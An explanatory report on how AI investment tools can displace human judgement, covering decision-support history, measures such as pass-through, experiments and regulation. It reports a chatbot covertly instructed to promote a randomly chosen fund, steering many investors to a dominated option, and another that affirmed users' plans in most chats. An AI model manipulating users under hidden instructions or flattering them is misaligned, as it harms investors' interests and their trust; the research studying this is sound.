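# Decision substitution by AI systems: when analytical tools displace human judgement in investment decisions

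## What decision substitution is and how to tell when it has happened

Decision substitution occurs when a tool's output determines a decision that a person formally makes. The person approves it but adds little or no independent judgement. This can happen wherever software produces recommendations for people to accept or reject, including in medicine, lending and investing. The tool may be anything from a scoring formula to a large language model.

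An investor keeps 30% of her savings in shares and the rest in bonds and cash. An app recommends raising the share portion to 70%. She remembers that she will need part of the money for a house deposit in three years, looks up how far share prices fell in 2008, and settles on 50%. A year later the app recommends 70% again. This time she presses "approve" without opening the explanation, and the app places the trades. The records for both years contain a recommendation followed by a human decision. But in the second year she would have approved 60% or 80% just as readily, so the app's recommendation determined how much of her money went into shares.

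Her first year with the app was an example of decision support, in which a tool supplies information or a recommendation and a human weighs it against other reasons before deciding. Her second year was an example of decision substitution. Had she signed an agreement that let the app rebalance her portfolio without asking, she would have chosen open delegation, in which a person knowingly hands the decision to a system and does not claim to review each choice. Everyone can then see that the system makes the decision and ask whether it is good enough to do so. Substitution obscures this because the human's approval suggests a check that never took place.

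None of this shows whether she ended up worse off. If 70% was the better allocation for her, she benefited from not thinking it through.

"Decision substitution" is a descriptive phrase, not an established legal term. A court looking at her second year would ask who advised her, whether the advice suited her and what she had agreed to.

### Where the idea comes from

The distinction between supporting a decision and making it is more than fifty years old. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) classified business decisions by how far a fixed procedure could settle them. They used the economist Herbert Simon's division of decisions into three phases: intelligence (noticing that there is something to decide), design (working out possible courses of action) and choice (picking one). If rules cover all three phases, the decision is "structured" and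 a computer can make it; otherwise, a manager has to supply the missing judgement.

Simon's phases help explain how a tool can take over most of a decision and still leave the choice to a human. Suppose an app decides when a portfolio needs attention and which three funds to show, and the investor picks one. She makes the final choice, but the app has already ruled out her other options, including leaving the portfolio unchanged.

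Gorry and Scott Morton expected more and more decisions to move from managers' judgement to formal rules. Their example was re-ordering stock, which had once been the job of a well-paid middle manager. By 1971 a formula could do it better, on average and for standard items, than most people. They did not expect this to put managers out of work, because they thought the supply of unsolved problems was endless. They were describing open delegation, in which an organisation studies a decision, finds a rule that works and deliberately hands the decision over. In decision substitution, the same shift happens without anyone having decided that it should.

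Arnott and Pervan (2005), in *A Critical Analysis of Decision Support Systems Research*, credit the pair with the term "decision support systems", although the pair's working paper of February 1971 still uses "management decision systems". By 1978, Scott Morton was calling the difference between decision making and decision support "a key concept" in *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*. He listed credit checks among the decisions that computers already made and portfolio management among those that they supported. His safeguard in the supported cases was that the manager remained present and could override the system's recommendations. According to Arnott and Pervan, a textbook that he wrote with Peter Keen in the same year narrowed the field to semi-structured decisions, where rules cover some phases but not others.

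Ginzberg and Stohr (1982) write in *Decision Support Systems* that a support system, by definition, belongs where full automation is impossible or undesirable. People may want a human to decide for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

These definitions classify systems by purpose. The research firm INPUT (1981) lists systems that "support, rather than replace, management judgment", but a system's purpose is a poor guide to how people use it. In a chapter of Fick and Sprague's *Decision Support Systems* (1980), Keen reviewed 30 published accounts of such systems and found that actual uses almost always differed from intended ones. Users even felt that they did not really use the systems to make decisions.

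Stabell (1975), in *Design and Implementation of Decision Support Systems*, examined the method behind an early portfolio-management system and found that it aimed to move managers from their existing way of deciding towards a prescribed one. *An Investment Decision Making System* (1975) describes a pension-fund system that significantly changed the jobs of the analysts and portfolio managers around it. Changing how people decide is a legitimate aim for a support tool, but it makes the boundary between support and substitution harder to see from outside. Ginzberg and Stohr complained that their colleagues had retreated from studying the decisions themselves, very likely because decision quality is hard to measure.

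Legal scholars came to the subject through health care, where "substitute decision-maker" is an established term for a person, often a relative, who makes medical choices for a patient who has lost the capacity to make them. The substitute must follow the patient's known wishes and values where possible. The Canadian law professor Ian Kerr applied the phrase to software in a 2018 blog post, *AIs as Substitute Decision Makers*. Kerr and Gruben (2019) developed the argument in *AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers*. They hold that in some medical specialties AI systems no longer support doctors' decisions and often make them.

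Kerr and Gruben start from what the Yale legal scholar Jack Balkin calls the "substitution effect", in which people treat robots and AI systems as special-purpose human beings in certain contexts and for certain purposes. Balkin regards the equivalence as partial and provisional, like that between sugar and an artificial sweetener. To explain what the effect does to the human, Kerr and Gruben use the term "agentic shift" from Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his experiments on obedience. It refers to the moment when people stop seeing a decision as theirs and merely carry it out. Kerr gives the example of driving through France with satellite navigation, when he followed the instructions even when he was fairly sure they were wrong, and his sense of direction got worse. Kerr and Gruben also suspect a shift in the other direction, in which people who get used to carrying out a machine's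 decisions begin to credit the machine with authority.

This is a hypothesis that Kerr and Gruben support with analogy and anecdote; they do not measure how often doctors defer. It is still a plausible explanation of the investor's second year, when the app had not changed but she had stopped treating the allocation as her decision.

### Five levels of autonomy

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), offers a newer vocabulary. It arranges AI systems along an "autonomy spectrum" according to the role left to the human. Its examples come mostly from savings and banking, so the table below adds an investment example for each level.

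| Level | Human role | What the AI does | Investment example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Supports on demand | Summarises a fund's charges when the investor asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the human | Compares index funds while the investor changes the criteria |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, with guidance from the human | Draws up a whole portfolio and asks how large a loss the investor could bear |
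| 4 | Approver | Prepares or starts actions; the human signs off key steps | Fills in the buy and sell orders and waits for a tap |
| 5 | Observer | Acts within limits set in advance; the human monitors | Rebalances every month and logs the trades |

From about level 4 upwards, the system is an AI agent, meaning it takes actions such as placing orders as well as answering questions.

Mills describes level 3 in two ways. In the review's summary, the AI recommends "while the human decides", but in its diagram the AI leads and the human offers guidance. Both descriptions can fit the same product at the same time. The spectrum sorts systems by what they may do and where the human's approval sits, but does not measure how much thought goes into that approval. The investor with the 70% recommendation, for example, had the same formal role in both years.

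Substitution seems most likely at level 4, because the software has done the work and the investor can agree with one tap, while disagreeing may take an evening. But it can also occur at level 1, for instance when a summary omits an exit fee and the investor buys based on the summary alone. It is less likely at level 5, where the investor no longer claims to decide each trade. She has openly delegated those decisions, provided she understood what she was agreeing to.

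Regulators often ask for a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve a system's output, or can change it, before it takes effect. Mills warns that this oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. According to the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) in *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, Canadian securities rules forbid firms from giving AI-generated advice without human oversight. The OSC sorts AI tools for investors into decision support, which gives recommendations, and automation, which makes investment decisions with minimal input from the user. A recommendation that someone approves without reading still counts as decision support under this classification, so evidence of how people behave is needed to tell whether a tool is supporting their decisions or making them.

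### Four measures

**Weight on advice** is the share of the distance from a person's first answer to the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

In her first year, the investor initially answered 30%, the app advised 70%, and she settled on 50%. Her weight on advice was (50 − 30) ÷ (70 − 30) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the app, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the initial answer.

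The average weight can hide differences between investors. Suppose ten investors start at 30% and the tool's estimate is 70%. The average weight is 0.5 if they all move to 50%, but also if five adopt the tool's answer and five disregard it. Even a weight of 1 does not prove substitution in a single case, since the investor may have read the reasoning and found it convincing. The measure also requires a first answer, which most real investors never write down, and asking for one may prompt the independent thinking whose absence the researcher hopes to detect.

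**Pass-through** avoids the need for a first answer. A researcher randomly gives some people one recommendation and some people another, then checks how much of the difference survives into their final decisions. Say one group hears 70% and ends up holding 52% in shares on average, and the other hears 20% and ends up holding 33.5%:

pass-through = (52 − 33.5) ÷ (70 − 20) = 18.5 ÷ 50 = 0.37

Random assignment makes the two groups alike in everything except the advice, apart from chance differences, so the tool's advice caused the 18.5-point gap. Pass-through is related to the first measure. Suppose each person's final answer is a blend of the advice and a private view, with weight *w* on the advice and 1 − *w* on the private view. If *w* does not depend on which recommendation the person hears, pass-through equals the average *w*. The figures above would result if everybody put a weight of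 0.37 on the advice and privately favoured about 41% in shares, since 0.37 × 70 + 0.63 × 41.4 ≈ 52.

Pass-through comes closest to the definition of substitution, because it shows whether the decision would have changed if the tool's output had. It can also reveal dependence that agreement misses. An investor who always holds five points less than the app recommends never agrees with it, but her pass-through is 1. Few firms will randomly vary the advice they give real clients, so most evidence on pass-through has to come from experiments with small or imaginary stakes.

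**The override rate** is the share of recommendations that the human does not follow. A reviewer who changes 30 of 1,000 recommendations has an override rate of 3%. Firms can get the rate directly from their logs, which makes it the easiest of the four to collect and probably the easiest to misread.

Suppose a tool is wrong in 30 cases out of 1,000. A careful reviewer who overrides exactly those 30 agrees with the tool 97% of the time. A bored reviewer who overrides 30 cases at random has the same agreement rate but catches, on average, about one of the errors. High agreement alone therefore can't establish whether the tool has displaced the reviewer's judgement, because a good reviewer will nearly always agree with a good tool.

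**The share of planted errors caught** separates the two reviewers. The firm or a researcher inserts known mistakes among the tool's recommendations, such as a portfolio full of shares for a client who needs the money next year, and counts how many the reviewer stops. If the reviewer stops five out of 20, the rate is 25%. The test should also measure the share of sound recommendations that the reviewer rejects, since somebody who rejects everything catches every error, and how well similar reviewers do on the same cases without the tool. If unaided reviewers spot 80% of the bad portfolios and reviewers who see the recommendation spot 25%, the tool has displaced human judgement. If unaided reviewers also spot only 25%, there was little judgement to displace. The planted errors should resemble the ones the tool really makes, and reviewers who know they are being tested will look harder than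 usual.

The OSC encountered the agreement problem in its own experiment. It asked Canadians online to divide a hypothetical $20,000 among shares, fixed income and cash after receiving a suggestion from a human, an AI tool or a human using an AI tool. Some suggestions were sound and others unsound. In the first wave, participants seemed to follow the unsound suggestion more closely, but this was because it put 20% into cash, which is about what people chose anyway. About three months later, the OSC ran a second wave in which the sound and unsound suggestions had the same cash share and a control group received no suggestion. Participants stayed closest to suggestions from a human using an AI tool, deviating 9% less than those advised by a human alone, but the differences between sources were not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

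None of these scales has a threshold at which support becomes substitution. The evidence of substitution is strongest when pass-through is close to 1 and reviewers approve planted errors that they would have caught without the tool.

### Why people follow tools, and why they refuse

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, which leads people to miss its errors. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use advice from an algorithm when similar advice from a human would be accepted, and algorithm appreciation is the opposite preference. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024), a paper on how organisations build and use algorithmic decision support, cites evidence of both aversion (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) and appreciation (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). A new tool therefore won't necessarily displace human judgement. In one review of clinical decision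 support that Meyer cites, practitioners used the system in only 34.2% of the events where they could have.

Meyer also reports a fairly consistent finding that a human working with an aid usually does no better than the better of the two alone. Less knowledgeable users with decision support can do worse than full automation would, and experts gain little from the support. So for a novice with a good tool, each override may be a mistake, and approving recommendations without thinking may be more profitable. But these comparisons measure only average performance on whatever the researchers scored. The app in the opening example may forecast markets very well without having any information about the house deposit.

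### Suitability, fiduciary duty and who holds the decision

Financial law requires a regulated adviser to recommend only what fits the client's circumstances, aims and tolerance for risk, a duty called suitability. If a client needs her house deposit in three years, putting 70% of it in shares may be unsuitable however good the forecasts are, because prices could fall just before she has to sell. The duty resembles the health-law rule that a substitute decision-maker must base decisions on the patient's own wishes, although an adviser recommends a decision rather than making it.

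Fiduciary duty is broader than suitability. It requires an adviser or manager to act with care and loyalty in the client's interest, so it covers conflicts of interest as well as whether a single recommendation fits the client. An adviser who picks the more expensive of two equally suitable funds because it pays a higher commission may meet the suitability standard and still breach a duty of loyalty. The rules vary by country and type of firm. Investment advisers in the United States owe a fiduciary duty under federal law, and UK and EU rules require suitability assessments from both advisers and managers who trade on a client's behalf.

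That last group works under discretionary mandates, in which the client signs once and sets limits, such as a maximum share of equities, and the manager then trades without asking. A client who receives advice decides on each transaction. The arrangement determines where to look for substitution. In an advised relationship, it can happen twice, if the adviser forwards the tool's recommendation unread and the client approves it unread. Under a mandate, the client has openly delegated the decisions, so her silence about a particular trade isn't a sign of substitution. Substitution can still happen if the manager promised human judgement but is passing on a model's orders. If the contract says that a model picks the trades, the manager has made no such promise and the client has knowingly delegated to the model.

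According to Mills, firms remain responsible for the services they provide, even when they rely on other companies' models. So an adviser who cannot explain why holding 70% in shares suited a client with a three-year horizon will get little help from saying that the app recommended it.

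## How far chatbot advice moves investors: experiments from South Korea and Germany

Two experiments published in August 2026 measured how far AI advice changes people's investment choices. In the first, South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio, a decision on which sensible savers can disagree, and most moved part of the way towards the AI's recommendation. In the second, which researchers in Germany ran online, participants chose between two index funds, and a chatbot persuaded many to pick the one that was certain to leave them with less money.

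### A pension portfolio with two AI recommendations

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, recruited 400 employees aged 35 to 55 who choose their own workplace pension investments and bear any losses. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns, risk grades and volatility. Participants then saw the same table again, with an AI-generated portfolio next to their own, and could change their answers. A computer simulation of each final portfolio determined a bonus of between 500 and 30,000 won, so both risk and return affected participants' pay.

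The experiment used a 2×2 design with four groups of 100 participants. Half saw an aggressive portfolio, with 60% in products graded as high or very high risk, and half saw a conservative one, with 20% in those products. Within each half, one group also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommendation, and the other saw only the numbers. All participants knew that an AI system had produced the portfolio, but not which system.

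Both portfolios came from OpenAI models that were current in spring 2024. GPT-4 Turbo produced the aggressive one and GPT-4o the conservative one, from the same prompt and product data. Each model's answers varied between runs. Choi and colleagues queried each model 100 times and used its most common answer, which appeared 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o. Today's models may well recommend something else, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a recommendation than of what chatbots now advise.

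A portfolio of eleven products has eleven weights, which makes it hard to say how far one portfolio is from another. The researchers drew a line from the conservative recommendation, C, to the aggressive one, A, and gave every portfolio *p* the position of the nearest point on it:

position of *p* = (A − C) · (*p* − C) ÷ |A − C|²

The conservative recommendation has position 0 and the aggressive one has position 1. The dot means multiplying the two differences for each investment product and adding up the results. The divisor is the sum of the squared differences between the two recommendations, which is 1,350 when weights are in percentage points.

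Suppose a saver moves 10 points from the product that guarantees her principal to Product 11, which is very risky. The aggressive portfolio holds 10 points less of the guaranteed product than the conservative one and 25 points more of Product 11, so she moves up the line by (10 × 10 + 25 × 10) ÷ 1,350, or about 0.26. If she moves the 10 points to the next-safest product instead, her position stays the same, because the aggressive portfolio also holds 10 points less of that product.

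After adjustment for starting positions, participants who saw the aggressive portfolio finished 0.37 further along the line than those who saw the conservative one (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43). About 37% of the difference between the recommendations therefore carried over into final decisions, a share known as pass-through.

This average mostly reflects a shift by many participants, rather than a minority copying the AI's portfolio outright. After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants revised their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the advice, and on average they went about half of the way. Including the people who changed nothing, the average weight on advice was 0.41. By the researchers' measure, nearly half of the revision consisted of changes that the AI had not suggested.

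The written explanation had no statistically detectable effect. Pass-through was 41% with it and 32% without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap could also be real, because a study of this size is unlikely to detect a modest effect.

The advice changed how much risk people took. The group that saw the aggressive portfolio put 13.7 percentage points more into high-risk products than the other group. Its members' portfolios had an expected return 1.2 points higher and volatility 2.1 points higher. Choi and colleagues found no detectable difference in the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's expected return above the safe rate per unit of volatility. But the Sharpe ratios of the two recommended portfolios differed by only 0.07. With 37% pass-through, the groups' ratios would have differed by less than 0.03, which the experiment might not have detected.

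Some participants overrated their own portfolios. After the task, 27% said their first portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%. Those who mistakenly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They may have ignored the advice because they were overconfident, or they may have overstated how good their own portfolio was afterwards to justify ignoring it.

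For the average participant, 37% falls well short of decision substitution. The procedure may have kept the figure low, because everyone had to settle on a portfolio before seeing the AI's, and the screen then showed the two side by side. A saver who opens a chatbot with no plan of her own may follow its advice more closely. Partial influence still matters, because two models from the same company, given the same data, left people with noticeably different amounts of risk in their pensions, and the participants had no way of knowing that another model would have advised something else.

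### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

The right portfolio depends on how much risk a person wants to take, so nobody can say whether the South Korean participants followed the AI too much or too little. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) designed a choice with a correct answer for every investor. The three economists, at the University of Bayreuth, recruited participants online.

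Each investor received 100 units of play money, convertible into pounds, in each of six periods. She first chose an amount, *x*, to put into an index fund every period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. She learned the exact fees of two fund providers only after this decision, and then chose between them. Both funds tracked the same fictitious index. Each provider charged an order fee, β, on every purchase and a management fee, α, taken as a share of the final value.

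Let G be the total that the index would produce from one unit invested in every period. The investor ends up with

final value = (*x* − β) × (1 − α) × G

Provider A has the lower order fee and the higher management fee. Since G is the same for both providers, A is better when

(*x* − β<sub>A</sub>)(1 − α<sub>A</sub>) > (*x* − β<sub>B</sub>)(1 − α<sub>B</sub>)

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms in *x* gives

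*x* < [β<sub>B</sub>(1 − α<sub>B</sub>) − β<sub>A</sub>(1 − α<sub>A</sub>)] ÷ (α<sub>A</sub> − α<sub>B</sub>)

G has dropped out, so the ranking of the two funds does not depend on how the index performs. A is always better for an investor who puts in less than this amount, and B is always better for one who puts in more. In economic terms, the better fund strictly dominates the other.

Suppose A charges a management fee of 2% and an order fee of 1, while B charges 1% and 2. The switching point, the investment at which both leave the same amount after fees, is (2 × 0.99 − 1 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01) = 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. An investor who puts in 50 has 49 × 0.98 = 48.02 left with A and 48 × 0.99 = 47.52 with B. If she puts in 200, she has 195.02 left with A and 196.02 with B. In the experiment, A charged 9% and 2 and B charged 3% and 6, so the switching point was about 67.

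Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Others first chatted with a human adviser or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers told the chatbot to promote a randomly chosen provider and let it choose its own arguments. Investors did not know about this instruction. The share choosing the better fund rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted that fund and fell by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

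The table gives the percentage of investors who chose the better fund in each group.

| Source of advice | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral label | 87.2 | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Chatbot, labelled as the bank's | 90.0 | 35.2 | 54.8 |
| Paid lay adviser | 80.1 | 48.8 | 31.3 |
| Paid professional adviser | 82.2 | 38.4 | 43.8 |

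The last column shows how much decisions changed when the researchers reversed the adviser's goal, which works like pass-through for a choice between two options. The chatbot's 53 points exceed the 37% in the South Korean study, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the Bayreuth investors had a live conversation with a newer model about a difficult calculation and had not committed to a fund beforehand.

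When asked neutrally for the better provider in 1,000 test cases, GPT-5 mini was right 99% of the time, so the bad advice did not come from a lack of ability.

The best evidence of displaced judgement comes from investors who put in 67 or more. On their own, 87.7% of them picked the better fund, but only 48.4% did after a chat with the neutrally labelled chatbot promoting the worse one. This resembles a test with planted errors, in which people approve a mistake they would have avoided without the tool. Some of the unaided investors were probably right for a poor reason, since always choosing the lower management fee gives the correct answer for large investments. That rule gives the wrong answer for small investments, and only 28.1% of those investing less than 67 chose correctly without help. That share rose to 74.4% when the chatbot promoted the better fund, so deferring to the chatbot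 greatly improved this group's choices when it was directed well.

The human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they were promoting, also moved people in both directions, but less. The bank-labelled chatbot beat lay advisers by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and by 13.6 when promoting the worse one. Greubel and colleagues also tested a smaller group of 200 people who reported working as financial advisers. Their influence was closer to the chatbot's, and when they promoted the worse fund, the gap was not statistically significant.

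The typical investor sent a single message to either kind of adviser, so longer exchanges do not explain the chatbot's advantage. The chatbot's replies were wordier and mentioned fees more often, but these differences explain little of the gap. Ratings of how persuasive each conversation was explain more of it. Those ratings came from GPT-5 mini, the same model that powered the chatbot, though ratings from another company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results.

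At the experiment's fees and average index returns, choosing the wrong fund cost an investor less than 10p, however much she invested. With so little at stake, it is reasonable to take a chatbot's word to save a minute of arithmetic. People might check more carefully with their life savings, but the experiment cannot show how much more.

### Advice that people liked but did not follow

Another experiment from 2026 found no statistically significant effect of advice on donations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The average was £25.80 among those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 among those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 among those who discussed it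 with nobody. Participants still rated the AI as far more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers.

Unlike the Bayreuth chatbot, this one had no instruction to promote anything. It affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the humans' £35.90. But when the researchers put the donation decision to the model directly, outside a conversation, it allocated the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

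An adviser that mainly repeats a person's own opinion has little influence on her decision. Maier and colleagues did not randomly vary what the AI recommended, so their result does not show how people would respond to a chatbot that pressed for a particular donation. The kind of decision probably matters too, because people know how generous they want to be better than they know which combination of fees is cheaper.

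The OSC's 2024 experiment, which found no significant difference between human, AI and blended advice, gives an earlier estimate of how far people follow a fixed suggestion. Investors classed as conservative by a questionnaire put 35% into shares when they received no suggestion, 28% on average after a sound suggestion of 20%, and 45% after an unsound suggestion of 75%. The two suggestions differed by 55 percentage points and the resulting decisions by 17, a pass-through of about 0.31. The pass-through was 0.30 for investors with a "balanced" profile and 0.20 for those with a "growth" profile.

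These figures pool all three sources of advice and compare people recruited about three months apart, so random assignment does not fully rule out other differences between the groups. Still, they are fairly close to the 37% in South Korea, where participants also saw a fixed set of numbers and had no conversation. Trust was a poor guide to behaviour among these Canadians as well. They reported similar trust in sound and unsound suggestions but stayed much closer to the sound ones.

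### Whether the advice fits the client

Choi and colleagues gave participants one of two portfolios regardless of their circumstances. A real adviser has to tailor the recommendation to the client, and a chatbot can appear to do so because people tell it about themselves. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested how much of that information affects the advice. They created 1,000 fictional clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, time horizon and attitude to risk, and asked four OpenAI models to build each client a portfolio from a list of 20 products.

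The researchers then fitted simpler statistical models to predict the AI's allocations from the client's details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the prediction. If one or two details contribute nearly everything, the AI has reduced a complicated decision to a rule of thumb. Ross and Lo call this "heuristic collapse". They score it by squaring each detail's share of the total contribution and adding up the squares, so a score of 1 means that the prediction depends on a single detail.

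The client's stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the weight in GPT-4o's allocations to shares, and the score was 0.78. For the newer GPT-5.4, the weight was 55%, still more than all other details combined. Making the models search the web for current market information lowered these weights only slightly, to 81% for GPT-4o and 51% for GPT-5.4. It also made GPT-5.4's portfolios more similar across clients.

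An investor who needs her house deposit in three years may still call herself aggressive. Advice based mainly on that word could lead her to put most of the deposit into shares. Ross and Lo point out that suitability covers both willingness to take risk and capacity for it, meaning the time and money to absorb a loss. Even willingness is hard to measure with one question, because people overstate their risk tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses.

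Ross and Lo cite a study by Fieberg and colleagues (2025), who found the same reliance on risk tolerance across 32 models and considered it broadly appropriate under modern portfolio theory. Ross and Lo reply that no correct rule should depend so heavily on one input. Their own test was limited because the fictional clients' ages and incomes were almost unrelated, unlike those of real people, and the models could not ask follow-up questions.

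If a chatbot gives little weight to the three-year deadline, the deadline may enter the decision only through the investor's own judgement. Her reluctance to follow the advice fully then protects her. In the Bayreuth experiment, the same reluctance would have cost her money whenever the chatbot promoted the better fund. Whether low pass-through is good for investors therefore depends on what the advice leaves out.

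### Persuasion, manipulation and disclosure

An adviser can change a client's mind and still leave the decision to her, as long as she receives accurate reasons that she can examine and reject. Persuasion becomes manipulation when it bypasses her judgement, for example by concealing something that would change how she weighs the advice. By that standard, the neutrally labelled chatbot in Bayreuth manipulated investors whichever fund it promoted, because they didn't know it had been instructed to promote one. The investors it steered to the better fund gained money, but many of them would have chosen the worse fund if the chatbot had been randomly assigned to promote that one.

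If manipulation requires harm, whether a chat is manipulative depends on whoever writes the hidden instruction, and the investor cannot see when that instruction changes. Only the chats that promoted the worse fund would be objectionable. This view has some appeal, since few people would complain about a hidden instruction to recommend whatever is cheapest for them.

The chatbot can also mislead investors without lying. For example, "This provider charges the lower order fee" is true and relevant, but it can still lead someone who invests a large amount to the wrong fund. Salespeople often select favourable facts, and most buyers allow for this, but someone who thinks she is talking to a neutral adviser has no reason to do the same.

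European law covers only part of this. As Greubel and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive AI only under strict conditions, including significant harm. Extra fees of a fraction of a percentage point may not look significant in any one year, but they add up over a 30-year investment. The Act also requires providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI, but not whose interests it serves.

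Disclosure is a common remedy for conflicts of interest, and Greubel and colleagues in Bayreuth tested a version of it. In one group, the chatbot appeared as a service of the investor's bank. Investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. The researchers expected this to make people more sceptical but found no detectable effect. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors in this group chose the better one, compared with 34.4% under the neutral label.

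The disclosure was vague because it omitted the size of the bonus and which fund would trigger it. A message such as "the bank earns more if you choose Provider A" might have worked better, but Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) in which explicit sponsorship labels did not significantly weaken a chatbot's ability to steer people towards sponsored products.

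A warning about a conflict of interest gives the investor a reason to distrust the advice, but it does not help her work out which fund is better. If she cannot calculate the switching point, she has to guess how far to discount the chatbot's argument. She may also discount good advice, because a bank's interest sometimes coincides with her own.

Customer complaints would not reliably expose the problem either. Investors rated the neutral chatbot's advice at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low ratings could trigger an audit, but the gap is so small that this check would miss many bad conversations.

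The main proposal would bar a firm from recommending a product if an equivalent one paid at least as much in every situation and more in some, unless the firm documented a reason specific to the client. This rule would apply to the worse index fund but not to the two pension portfolios in South Korea, because each of those pays more than the other in some situations.

Some rules already go beyond disclosure. EU law prohibits firms from giving staff incentives to recommend one product when another would serve the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that a comparable limit applies to how a firm programs its chatbot. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest governs brokers' recommendations to retail customers, and a firm cannot satisfy it through disclosure alone.

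### The SEC's proposal on predictive data analytics

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, tried to go further three years before these experiments appeared. On 26 July 2023, it proposed rules that would have required brokers and investment advisers to examine the technology they used in dealing with investors (SEC, 2023). If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. The commissioners voted 3–2 to issue the proposal, according to Powell's *SEC proposes rules on predictive analytics, internet advisers* (2023).

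Gensler (2023), who chaired the SEC at the time, traced the problem to what a firm's software optimises for. If the target includes the firm's own revenue, the software can favour the firm in its dealings with every customer at once. His examples included flashing buttons and push notifications. Crenshaw (2023), in *Statement on Conflicts of Interest*, also pointed to notifications that firms may design to affect their customers' trading.

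Many of these prompts don't recommend anything specific, so they can fall outside Regulation Best Interest. The law professor James Tierney (2023) thought the SEC's proposed rule would fill this gap. In *The SEC’s data analytics rule and the “Netflix problem” in securities regulation*, he compared brokers' apps with Netflix, whose recommendations aim to keep people watching. He considered the move away from disclosure the most important part of the proposal, and he supported it because the technology is opaque and ordinary investors are poorly placed to protect themselves.

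The rules would have required a broker whose chatbot behaved like the bank's in Bayreuth to remove or neutralise the bias towards the fund that paid the bonus. But they would have covered only brokers and investment advisers, not a general-purpose chatbot from any other company. They also dealt only with conflicts of interest, so they would not have applied to a model that favours riskier portfolios for no commercial reason.

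The critics' best argument was that the proposal was too broad. Uyeda, one of the commissioners who opposed it, noted in *Statement on the Proposals re* (2023) that it covered any "analytical, technological, or computational function" that predicts or guides investment behaviour. The SEC acknowledged in the proposal that a spreadsheet with financial calculations would count. Uyeda thought that a desktop calculator, and perhaps even an abacus, might count too, and that firms would waste countless hours documenting why such tools were harmless.

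Uyeda also called the proposal unnecessary, since the SEC had tightened its rules on conflicts in 2019. That argument is less convincing for prompts that are not recommendations, and Uyeda himself said that the SEC should have written a narrower rule if it saw a gap there. Another commissioner, Hester Peirce, objected that "disclosure is not an option" under the proposal, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC proposal would require brokers, advisors to remediate conflicts*. The Investment Adviser Association, a trade group, complained that the SEC had produced no data showing that a new rule was needed.

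On 12 June 2025, under a new chair, Paul Atkins, the SEC announced that it was withdrawing 14 proposals from the previous administration, including *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023). It said in the withdrawal notice that it did not intend to issue a final version and that any future action would require a new proposal. Most observers had doubted that the new Commission would adopt any of the 14, according to Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry body that had objected to the compliance burden, welcomed the decision, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. US brokers and advisers remain bound by Regulation Best Interest and their fiduciary duties when they give advice through a chatbot.

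## A banker with the final say: what human review of AI advice adds

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested whether human review improves AI advice at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The bankers changed much of the AI's advice without making it more accurate, but customers followed the advice more when they knew a banker had been involved. Firms that use AI to produce advice often promise that a person checks it first, and customers may reasonably assume that the check makes the advice better.

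### The savings-bank experiment

The bank was considering whether to let its customers invest in personal loans. An investor in such a loan earns interest if the borrower repays and loses money if the borrower defaults. The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans from a lending platform. It predicted defaults from the loan's size, term, interest rate and monthly instalment, and the borrower's income, occupation and reason for borrowing. Its predictions were right for 73% of loans outside its training data. The AI converted each prediction into one of seven risk grades and recommended investing if the expected payoff was higher than the payoff from keeping the money.

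Twenty-seven experienced bankers then assessed ten loans each. They first worked without help, grading each loan's risk and recommending for or against investing. Then they saw the AI's risk grade and could change both answers. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that bankers would have to work out what the grade implied. Bankers were free to disagree with the AI, and they earned €10 for each correct recommendation among two that the researchers picked at random.

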